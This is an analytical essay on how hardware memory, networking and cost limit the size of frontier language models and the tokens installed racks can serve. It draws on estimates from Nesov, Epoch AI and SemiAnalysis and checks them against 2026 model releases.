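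Glenn Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, uses the price of the same model, GPT-4.5, to estimate how many servers it needed. Lockwood helped support the training of a very large model at Microsoft before moving to the storage company VAST. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's mainstream model at the time. Lockwood reasons that if the two had similar profit margins and GPT-4o ran on one H100 server, GPT-4.5 needed about 15 servers, or 120 chips. By Nesov's shortcut, those servers could hold 9.6 trillion parameters, not far from his 7.2 trillion.

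That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a price per token reflects the chip time each token uses, not the number of chips needed to hold one copy of the model. A larger group of servers can also serve more people at once. OpenAI may have charged extra because it had few chips to spare. It deprecated the model in April 2025 and shut it down in July.

### Google's and Amazon's systems

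Companies that used Google's or Amazon's chips faced a looser limit on model size in 2025. By Nesov's figures, Google's Trillium scale-up systems had 8 terabytes of memory and Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra had 6, several times as much as Nvidia's eight-chip servers. One Trillium system could therefore hold about 8 trillion parameters at four bits per parameter, or 4 trillion at eight bits. Nesov infers that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had several trillion parameters and ran on these systems, and that OpenAI kept the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship because OpenAI depended on Nvidia.

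A GB200 rack has more memory than a Trillium or Trainium 2 Ultra system, so by late 2025 Nvidia's problem was that builders had installed too few racks. Google was already moving to its next TPU, Ironwood. The smallest Ironwood pod has 256 chips and about 50 terabytes of memory, more than twice as much as a Rubin rack, and a full pod links up to 9,216 chips. Nesov expected Google and Anthropic to have about a gigawatt of Ironwood during 2026, enough to serve flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters.

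Comparing Nvidia racks with Google pods by total memory leaves out how their chips are connected. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can reach every other through a central set of switches. Pope says Google's arrangement is very different, so a pod with the same memory may not handle traffic between a model's experts equally well.

Nvidia now also sells Rubin racks alongside racks of Groq 3 LPX chips, which can keep the experts' weights out of high-bandwidth memory by holding them in memory built into the chip. Fu and colleagues calculate that a system that splits the work between the two kinds of chip and uses multi-token prediction could ideally produce 2.48 times as many tokens per GPU as conventional serving, though they did not test the Groq hardware. If the approach works at scale, Nesov's assumption that weights take up half of the high-bandwidth memory will no longer hold.

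### Can a company spread the experts over many servers?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that DeepSeek had already served a large model across dozens of small servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a decoding unit of 40 servers and 320 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. Each chip holds one expert, and 64 chips hold the shared expert and spare copies of heavily used experts. The chips exchange data over InfiniBand, the slower network between servers. The 320 chips together have 25.6 terabytes of memory, nearly twice as much as a GB200 rack.

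The weights fill less than 3 percent of that memory, so DeepSeek didn't need all of it. Spreading the experts across 320 chips left each chip very little to read, and the chips all read at the same time, so their reading times didn't add up as they do in a pipeline. DeepSeek later used a smaller unit of 18 servers and 144 chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

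With the weights spread so thinly, the network becomes the main limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates how fast such a system could run if computation took no time. Each chip handles 32 tokens at once and exchanges data with nine experts for each token. Each exchange involves about 7,000 numbers, sent at one byte each and returned at two. At 50 gigabytes per second, all these exchanges take 121 microseconds. The chips alternate between two batches, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds, and 61 layers bring the total to 14.8 milliseconds per pass. The same calculation for a GB200 rack gives 0.82 milliseconds.

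Nesov's target allows 37.5 milliseconds, so the objection holds for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. He replies that the design may not work for the largest models, because the data have to cross the network twice in every layer and bigger models tend to have more and wider layers. A model with twice as many layers, each three times as wide, would have roughly 18 times as many active parameters. Its transfers would take six times as long, or 89 milliseconds, which is far too slow.

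But networks have also improved. Each Nvidia Rubin chip has about 225 gigabytes per second in each direction for traffic outside the rack, 4.5 times the speed in DeepSeek's calculation. At that speed, the 89 milliseconds would shrink to about 20, and the main obstacle would be the fixed delay of each crossing, which the calculation does not include.

DeepSeek's newer work strengthens the objection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that handles the experts in small groups, so that the chips compute with one group while data for the next are still in transit. DeepSeek found that communication took less time than computation within each layer, and concluded that a slower network need not slow the model down. Its method ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software that doesn't overlap communication with computation.

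According to the same work, the transfers can be hidden completely when a chip can do at most 6,144 operations for each byte it can send. An H100 at full speed does about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, or 40,000 for each byte it can send over InfiniBand, so it would spend much of its time waiting for transfers. In decode, however, chips compute at well below full speed, which leaves more time for transfers.

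Smaller models don't need a whole rack. Fu and colleagues tested three models with 229 to 397 billion parameters on a GB200 rack and varied how many chips the experts were spread across. Standard decoding was fastest with 16 or 32 chips in every test, and slower with 64. Nesov's claim is about models at least ten times as large, and nobody has published a comparable test of one. His bound therefore marks the size at which serving probably starts to get slower, more expensive or harder to engineer, though good software can raise that size.

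### How sparse are the largest models?

Whether hardware was still limiting model size in 2026 depends heavily on the models' sparsity. Nesov's preferred sizes up to 2027 assume a sparsity of 8, but developers who publish their figures use much higher sparsity. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, a sparsity of 33.

At a sparsity of 30, Nesov doubles the best ratio to 240 training tokens per active parameter. A 2026 training budget would then suit a model with just under a trillion active parameters and about 29 trillion in total. This model is slightly too large for two GB200 racks and well above the bound for GB300, whereas the 10-trillion-parameter version fits in a single rack. For 2027, Nesov calculates a model size of 96 trillion parameters at the higher sparsity, somewhat above the bound of 83 trillion.

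Other LessWrong users have questioned why Nesov assumes the lower figure. He answers that Chinese developers design for servers that can hold about a trillion parameters, but have too little computing capacity to train models with many active parameters, so they fill the remaining memory with extra experts. He argues that for a fixed total size, more active parameters would give a better model. Sparser models also need more training text. He thinks only about 200 trillion tokens of unique text and other data exist, which would already be too little for the best 2027 model.

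Nesov's critics doubt that figure too, since the leading companies may have collected much more from images, video and their own users' code. One critic cited Farseer, a newer formula for predicting training results, which implies that larger training budgets should go disproportionately into data. Companies would then prefer smaller models than Nesov expects. Nesov assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays roughly constant, and says this is mostly a prior expectation. The critic became more open to low sparsity in the largest models, but was not convinced about the ratio.

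Pope expects smaller models because a company pays to serve a model as well as to train it, so it can save money by training a smaller one for longer. As a rule of thumb, he expects companies to spend similar amounts on initial training, later reinforcement learning and serving. According to Patel's programme, models may therefore be trained on 100 times as much data as would be best if only training cost money. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, so this would mean about 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the training budget of 2024 would have produced a model of about a trillion parameters at a sparsity of 8, which fits the servers of the time. But training it would have taken some 260 trillion tokens, more than Nesov thinks exist, so companies probably stopped well short of that ratio. Still, the models of 2024 may have been small partly because companies wanted to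 save on serving, a reason that better hardware would not have removed.

### Are giant models worth the trouble?

Lockwood doubts that companies should want giant models. OpenAI's first reasoning model was received far more warmly than GPT-4.5 and cost much less to run, though he infers that it was trained on a smaller, older cluster. Training a giant model also takes months of round-the-clock work by specialists on untested hardware. In data from about two dozen production training runs, Lockwood found that developers seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days. He thinks companies are still building giant training clusters mostly because of sunk costs, since they planned the clusters when GPT-4 was new.

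GPT-4.5 is a poor test of this view. It was a large model without reasoning training, competing with smaller models that had it, so its reception can't show how much size is worth when the training is the same. It also ran on hardware that made it slow and expensive. A better test would be a large reasoning model served from racks with enough memory. The strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI sold in late 2026 may fit that description, but their list prices are consistent with either very large models served efficiently or much smaller ones sold at a high margin.

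## How many tokens can the installed hardware produce, and at what cost?

Outsiders don't know how large the leading companies' models are, so they can only calculate serving capacity for an open model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that if every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 served only Kimi K2.6, together they could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second. The range is wide because the rate depends on how much text the model has to process before it starts generating.

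The imagined fleet has 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, with about 40 percent of the world's AI computing speed. Each request produces 1,000 output tokens from an input of 8,000 tokens (general use), 25,000 (typical of coding agents) or 128,000 (a long agent session). Every user must receive at least 35 tokens per second, about as fast as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 ran when Epoch AI checked.

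### How long a rack takes to serve a batch

Epoch AI starts from the fact that a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so each stage takes as long as the slower of the two:

stage time = the larger of arithmetic time and memory time

Let B be the number of users who share the rack. In prefill, the stage that reads the input, the formulas are:

weight operations per token = 2 × active parameters

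attention operations per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

arithmetic time = B × input tokens × (weight operations ÷ 4-bit speed + attention operations ÷ 8-bit speed)

memory time = (bytes of weights + B × bytes of KV cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

Attention is the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones, and the heads are separate comparisons that run in parallel. The chips compute attention at higher precision than the rest of the model, so the formula has two speeds.

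Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so the weights require 64 billion operations per token. A GB200 rack can do 720 million billion 4-bit operations per second, so the weight operations for each user's 8,000 tokens take about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. Fetching the weights takes 0.9 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and storing each user's cache adds 0.0005 milliseconds. With more than one user, arithmetic takes longer than moving data.

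In decode, the stage that writes the output, the rack fetches the weights and caches again for every token:

memory time = output tokens × (bytes of weights + B × average bytes of KV cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

For 1,000 output tokens this comes to 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at most 0.5B milliseconds, so memory is always the limit here. Kimi K2.6's design slightly shifts the balance between arithmetic and memory by storing a compressed KV cache and calculating directly on it, which roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic in decode but greatly reduces the amount of data to move.

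### Doing both stages at once

The memory connections are mostly idle during prefill, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode. Operators exploit this with chunked prefill, in which the rack works through the next users' input in pieces while it writes output for the current ones. The time for a full cycle then depends on whichever resource has more total work:

cycle time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

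output per second = B × output tokens ÷ cycle time

The two times are equal at about 870 users. Adding users up to that point raises total output because they share the same fetches of the weights. Beyond it, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so extra users only slow everyone's answers. At 870 users, the rack produces about 667,000 tokens per second and completes a cycle in 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds if the stages ran one after the other.

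The crossover is approximate because Epoch AI gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3B milliseconds in one step and 0.5B in another. The lower figure would move the crossover to about 1,090 users. Input length matters much more. Attention arithmetic grows with the square of input length, so at 25,000 tokens the crossover falls to 130 users.

Speculative decoding also reduces memory time relative to arithmetic time. It works like multi-token prediction, except the guesses can also come from a separate small model. Epoch AI assumes it makes decode three times as fast when memory is the limit, and that total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With 400 users, for instance, memory time drops from about 1,070 milliseconds to 360, so arithmetic, at 600 milliseconds, becomes the limit and the rack produces 1.8 times as much.

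Speculative decoding lets the rack reach its maximum output with fewer users, but doesn't raise that maximum. By the same equations, the crossover falls from 870 users to about 220, or fewer after counting the arithmetic wasted on wrong guesses.

### Checking the formulas against real machines

At its rated speed, a GB200 rack would produce 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second (Epoch AI gives both figures), and the whole fleet would produce 36 billion per second. Epoch AI used InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, to find out how far real systems fall short of these rates. According to *About InferenceX*, the benchmark tests open models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others, and SemiAnalysis publishes the code and logs so that anyone with the same hardware can repeat the tests.

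Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, on Nvidia chips. Each run recorded how long users waited for the first token and how quickly the others followed. Epoch AI then adjusted three numbers until its formulas matched these times as closely as possible:

- Chips achieved 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed.
- They achieved 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth. This figure also absorbs the time that chips spend exchanging data with each other, which the formulas leave out.
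- Each step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds.

With these corrections, a GB200 rack produces 400,000 tokens per second at the shortest input length. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the first correction, which alone lowers the figure from 640,000 to 65 percent of that, or 416,000. The poor memory efficiency hardly matters once enough users share each fetch. The fixed delay also matters less in a large batch, so the best batch size in the corrected model is far more than 870 users. At the minimum of 35 tokens per second per user, one rack can serve about 11,400 users at once.

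The next table gives Epoch AI's results for the whole fleet, followed by figures calculated from them. The conversion from racks to gigawatts is based on the first building at Abilene, which has about 50,000 GB200 chips and 103 megawatts of IT power. That is 148 kilowatts per rack, or about 6,700 racks per gigawatt. GB300 racks may need somewhat more power.

| Input tokens per request | Output per second, whole fleet | Input and output per second, whole fleet | Output per second, average rack | Output per second, 1 GW of IT power |
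|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 417,000 | 2.8 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 125,000 | 840 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 10,400 | 70 million |

Output falls 40-fold between the shortest and longest requests, but the total number of tokens processed falls less than threefold. The racks are still busy with long requests, but they spend most of their time processing input tokens.

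A one-gigawatt site running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 could handle 80 million short requests at once, but only 2 million of the longest, at 35 tokens per second each. That would be ample for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because few of them are waiting for an answer at any moment. But the site could quickly run out of capacity if a few million of those users each kept a coding agent working all day. A model with ten times as many active parameters would cut these numbers to very roughly a tenth.

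### Where the estimate could be wrong

The benchmark runs used systems much smaller than a full 72-chip rack. Epoch AI's uncorrected formulas overestimated output in those runs by a factor of five on average, but the correction for a full rack is only a factor of 1.6. The smaller correction is plausible because Epoch AI notes that the error was smaller in runs with high throughput. But if full racks fell short by a factor of five, the fleet would produce about 7 billion tokens per second from short requests instead of 20 billion. The calibration also uses the same three numbers for all chips and systems, although some have better software than others.

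Kimi K2.6 is only a stand-in for the models people mostly use, and some of those, such as GPT-5.5, were probably much larger. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on small, cheap models.

The estimate also assumes that the hypothetical fleet serves the public full time. Companies use many of their chips for research and training, and some of the racks sold in late 2025 would not have been running until 2026. The total also includes chips owned by many companies. Epoch AI points out that users other than the leading AI developers account for much of the world's AI computing capacity. These users probably include less prominent language-model companies and the operators of image generators, video generators and recommender systems. On the other hand, the estimate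 leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips and all of Nvidia's older ones, which together have about 60 percent of the world's AI computing speed.

The assumption that each request is processed from scratch affects the estimates for agents most. A coding agent sends dozens of requests in one session, and each contains nearly everything from the session so far. A company that keeps the KV cache between requests only has to process the new part.

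SemiAnalysis measures this kind of work with AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, the tests replay sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, agreed to share. SemiAnalysis removes the text and code but keeps the length and timing of each request. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In the last request of an example session, the system reads 234,900 input tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390 output tokens.

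Long requests processed from scratch are limited by arithmetic, but caching makes memory the main bottleneck in agent sessions. Without caching, the rack in that example would have to process 236,500 input tokens, almost 150 times as many as it does with caching. Each decode pass still has to read the user's entire cache, which would be about 8.3 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6.

Memory also limits a GB200 rack to about 1,500 caches of this size once the weights are loaded. Agents often pause while they run a program or wait for a person. According to SemiAnalysis, operators therefore have to move some caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, and send each request to the machine that already holds the relevant cache.

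### What a million tokens cost to produce

The cost of a rack is Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power divided by 6,700 racks per gigawatt. The calculation below assumes that the hardware lasts 5 years and the buildings and electrical equipment last 15, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the site draws 1.2 times its IT power all year.

| Cost | Calculation | Per rack per year |
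|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $26 billion ÷ 6,700 racks ÷ 5 years | $0.77 million |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $12 billion ÷ 6,700 racks ÷ 15 years | $0.12 million |
| Electricity | 148 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours × $0.08 | $0.12 million |
| Total | | $1.01 million |

An average rack serving short requests without interruption would produce about 13 trillion output tokens a year at a cost of $0.08 per million, or less than a hundredth of a cent per request. The cost per million output tokens rises to $0.26 when each request has 25,000 input tokens, and to about $3 when each has 128,000. All of these figures include the cost of processing the input.

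The $3 figure is too high for an agent whose cache is already in memory. With speculative decoding, writing 1,000 tokens requires reading a 4.5-gigabyte cache about 333 times. At 30 percent of rated bandwidth, those reads occupy the rack for about 9 milliseconds, compared with 96 milliseconds for a request with nothing cached. The cost would fall to about $0.30 per million output tokens, or somewhat more once new input and fixed delays are included. This saving is probably the main reason sellers can offer such large discounts on cached input.

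The total leaves out staff, repairs and the cost of capital. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, the annual cost rises to about $1.4 million per rack, or $2.18 per chip-hour. An independent measurement supports this figure. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a run of the newer model Kimi K3 in which each B300 chip processed 6,083 tokens per second at an estimated $0.10 per million tokens, which implies about $2.19 per chip-hour. The price per token is low because it presumably counts every token processed, most of them cached input. The close match is partly luck, since a hardware life of four years instead of five would add about $0.2 million per rack per year even before financing.

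Some companies pay much less for the same computing performance. Epoch AI calculates that in late 2025 a dollar spent on GB300 chips bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the older H100 and H200. A dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought 4.4 times as much, and a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much. This comparison leaves out differences in memory and networking, but a company that uses its own chips may well produce tokens for less than this example suggests.

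### Why list prices are so much higher

In May 2026, Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for its Kimi K2.6 model, and charged separately for input. Epoch AI guessed that this price was close to Moonshot's cost. In the example, short requests cost a fiftieth as much to serve, so either Moonshot's margin was large or its machines were far less productive than an ideal rack.

Idle time accounts for part of the gap, because a company has to install enough racks for its busiest hours. Hardware and buildings make up almost 90 percent of the cost in the table, so a rack with no users costs nearly as much as a full one. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* calls the share of capacity that serves paying customers billable utilization. At an illustrative utilization of 30 percent, each token costs 3.3 times as much as it would at full utilization.

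Cost also depends on the type of server. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 chip serving the model DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Tokens could therefore cost about four times as much for a company with only the smaller servers. At 25,000 input tokens per request, financing costs, 30 percent utilization and the smaller servers together raise the cost from $0.26 to about $5 per million output tokens. Moonshot could therefore have been selling near cost, as Epoch AI guessed, but only if its operations were much less efficient than assumed in the fleet model.

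The gap is far wider for the strongest models. At list price, a request to GPT-6.2 Astra with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs 10.4 cents, about 1,300 times as much as the same request in the Kimi K2.6 example. Financing, 30 percent utilization and a 50 percent gross margin multiply the cost by nine, which leaves a factor of about 150 unexplained. If Astra had ten times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6, a factor of about 15 would remain. A larger model, a higher margin, faster service or less efficient hardware could each explain some of it, but an outsider can't tell from the price how much each contributes.

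### How fast capacity is growing

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI arithmetic speed was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and its memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. Since the slower-growing resource eventually becomes the limit, Epoch AI projected that serving capacity for a fixed model and request length would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. The projections for short and long requests were almost the same.

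The Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li at Epoch AI introduced in November, compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by arithmetic speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data and reports that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to serve agents per unit of arithmetic therefore rose by about 77 percent.

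The lower figure for arithmetic reflects a shorter and more recent period. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds average growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, close to the rate used in May. That average includes the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in a year. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. After a boom in sales, the total stock of chips grows faster than sales for a while and then slows to the same rate, so growth of 2.6 times in the latest year is what we would expect from these sales figures.

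The higher figure for agents is consistent with cached sessions depending mostly on memory, since memory bandwidth was growing faster than arithmetic speed. Bandwidth probably doesn't explain the whole figure, because 4.6 is also higher than Epoch AI's bandwidth estimate of 4.1. Over the same period, buyers moved from eight-chip servers to racks, and the DeepSeek R1 test shows how much the connections between chips can add. NVIDIA reports an even larger gain in a benchmark of coding agents, with GB300 racks running up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. This is a manufacturer's best result, for one model and one set of speed requirements.

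The May projection was therefore probably too high for short requests and too low for agents. If capacity for short requests grows at the same rate as arithmetic throughput, the fleet's 20 billion tokens per second would become 52 billion by the end of 2026 instead of 68 billion. A single company's capacity can grow faster than the world total. Epoch AI found that OpenAI tripled its datacenter power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, before counting any gain from better chips.

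Better software can also raise capacity without construction. According to Wing VC, AMD's MI355X chip produced 192 tokens per second with the model Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source serving program. The gain was 19-fold mostly because the first version suited the chip so badly, so companies that have already tuned their software can't expect a similar gain.

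Gains from hardware depend on when each new generation of chips arrives. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023, but performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled as Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, came to account for most new spending. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further, though the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull in sales before the next generation.

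## How soon after installation does a cluster serve the public?

A developer that rents a new cluster doesn't have to use it to serve the public, although the fleet estimates assumed it would. Setting up the hardware causes only a short delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The developer can then use the cluster for its own research for much longer.

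### Why new racks may go to training first

A developer divides its machines among four jobs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and learns from the results. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to decide what to try at full scale. The fourth job is serving, which means running trained models for users.

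In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task, a program grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the work is writing the attempts, which is decode, the same process the model uses to answer customers. A very large model therefore benefits from big scale-up systems in both cases. Pretraining depends less on such systems because the text already exists, as it does in prefill.

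In Nesov's account, a company spends several months to a year with too few new racks to serve a larger flagship model to everyone. Those early racks may still match the whole previous generation in total computing power, and the older machines are already busy. He therefore expects developers to use the early racks for reinforcement learning on the next model, then to serve that model once the bulk of the new hardware is installed. Older servers could also do the training, but they generate each attempt more slowly, so fewer rounds of learning fit into a few months.

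Reinforcement learning could use a great deal of hardware, but developers may run short of tasks to train on. Nesov estimates that a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. If a large model's output costs $10 per million tokens, $3 billion buys 300 trillion tokens. A task that takes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each uses 320,000 tokens, so three months would cover nearly a billion tasks. Nesov doubts that developers have anywhere near that many distinct tasks. A company that runs short of them has less reason to keep a cluster from its customers.

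OpenAI's site at Abilene fits this order of use fairly well. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. Two of Abilene's eight buildings hold about that many, and only those two were open between December 2025 and May 2026. OpenAI launched Astra in September, as the fifth and sixth buildings were opening. But the company calls the whole effort its largest training run and doesn't say how much of it was reinforcement learning.

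Elsewhere, some of the early racks served customers from the start. NVIDIA says that OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, entirely on GB200 racks. If serving a model doesn't yet require all of a developer's new chips, the developer can use the rest for research.

### How much goes to serving?

Outsiders know more about AI companies' total computing capacity than about how they divide it between research and serving users. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of datacenter capacity at the end of 2025, and put Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts in an internal memo. Nesov cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that OpenAI needed 1.4 gigawatts for inference in September 2025. That would have left little for research, unless the estimate also includes machines Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models.

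Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $8.9 billion seems to be the whole computing bill, since Epoch AI had reported spending of about $3 billion in the first quarter and an expected $6 billion in the second.

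The other half of the calculation comes from Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026). In it, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (no relation to the podcaster) puts the cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. If all its serving hardware had earned that much, serving would have accounted for 36 to 55 percent of Anthropic's computing bill. The true share could be higher, because $50 million is a peak, or lower, because some sales run on machines that cloud companies pay for. Pope's rule of thumb, which assumes equal spending on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, would put the share at a third.

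Higher margins on serving let a company pay for more computing that doesn't serve customers. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI lost money on every request when it served GPT-4 on Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation), so investors had to cover that loss as well as the cost of research. At Anthropic's best rate, the revenue from one megawatt of serving pays for that megawatt and two to four more. According to the podcast's summary, companies shift computing from inference to training as they come closer to automating their own research.

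The companies' statements to investors suggest the same priority. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. 9to5Google (2026) reports that when an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, how he divides TPUs between Google and its customers, he said the first priority is whatever Google needs to compete at the frontier.

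The public can still gain when a company uses a smaller share of its computing capacity for serving. If the company triples its total capacity while cutting the serving share from a half to a third, serving capacity doubles, though it would have tripled had it grown in step with construction.

### Rented machines and the clouds' own machines

A developer's own total computing leaves out some of the machines that serve its models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing and decide what to run on it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to the two developers' models through products such as Azure and Bedrock, on hardware that the cloud company controls. OpenAI can move a cluster it rents from serving to research, but it can't move the hardware Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models.

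Epoch AI guesses that machines of this second kind would add around 25 percent to each developer's total. For OpenAI, 25 percent would be nearly half a gigawatt on top of the 1.9, and the upper bound is 50 percent. Since all of this extra capacity serves customers, it matters more to the public than its share of the total suggests. If OpenAI used half of its own capacity to serve customers, adding 25 percent through the clouds would raise its serving capacity by half.

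Mixing the two can also exaggerate growth. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about three times OpenAI's 2025 total. Nesov points out that Dylan Patel's similar figure for Anthropic includes the cloud companies' machines, and estimates that each developer itself controls only 3 to 4 gigawatts. If the other forecasts also include those machines, they greatly overstate the growth in capacity available for training.

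In 2025, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which covers delivering its products, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Abilene is a convenient indicator of when OpenAI got its racks, but Microsoft's sites may therefore have mattered more for serving the public.

### The releases of 2026

In late 2025 Nesov made several predictions that can now be checked. The table lists the main releases and the hardware known to be running at the time.

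| Date | Release | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Served on Hopper servers and GB200 racks; two of eight Abilene buildings open |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Served only on GB200 racks; two Abilene buildings open |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Served on GB200 racks; two Abilene buildings open |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | New Carlisle above one gigawatt since March; Google's Ironwood TPUs on sale since November 2025 |
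| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Colossus 2 above one gigawatt since June |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Four to six Abilene buildings open |
| By November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | All eight Abilene buildings open |
| Late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | About a year after Ironwood went on sale |

### OpenAI's larger flagships came roughly on time

Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the fairly small GPT-5 as its flagship until OpenAI and Microsoft had enough 72-chip racks, which he thought would happen in mid to late 2026. He thought a bigger model would probably appear much sooner, but with a high price or tight limits.

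OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the model's release date as April 23, with developer access a day later. NVIDIA confirms that the model runs on GB200 racks. Nesov believes it is about as large as Anthropic's Opus models, partly because OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT‑5.4. If he is right, OpenAI matched the size of late 2025's flagship models slightly earlier than he expected, and at an ordinary price.

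His general rule was more accurate than his specific date. He had estimated that a company needs 12 to 18 months after a new system first becomes available in the public cloud to get enough capacity to serve a large user base. He dates meaningful access to GB200 racks to spring 2025, so by his rule companies would reach that capacity between spring and autumn 2026. GPT-5.5 arrived at the beginning of that period and Astra near its end.

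Whether OpenAI lacked racks before then depends on how it allocated its chips, which nobody outside the company knows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that Blackwell chips supplied most of it. Each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so OpenAI had at least 340,000 Blackwell chips. At Abilene's power per chip, they would draw around 700 megawatts, close to the "high hundreds" that Nesov thought a large flagship needed. But some of those chips were in eight-chip servers rather than racks, and research used a share of the rest. If half of the chips served the public, OpenAI was still well short of what Nesov thought was needed.

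The training schedule raises more doubt about the hardware explanation. Nesov cites a press report from March 24 that OpenAI had only recently finished pretraining the model that became GPT-5.5. The company released it a month later. If a shortage of racks had held up the finished model, it should have spent longer in restricted use. OpenAI may have timed the training so that the model would be ready when the racks were, as Nesov would expect, but the dates would be the same if the company released each model as soon as it was ready.

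Astra is a somewhat better test. OpenAI gave it to selected organisations on September 3 and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The rollout was slow enough that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "messy". Notebookcheck attributes the staged release to a risk level that no earlier OpenAI model had reached, which would explain the delay without a hardware shortage. OpenAI also limited use in the ordinary chat window, where subscribers paying $100 a month got 50 Astra messages a week and those paying $200 got 200. Safety concerns don't explain why the second group could send four times as many. Scarce or expensive computing would, although a company with plenty of hardware might also set such limits to sell the more expensive plan.

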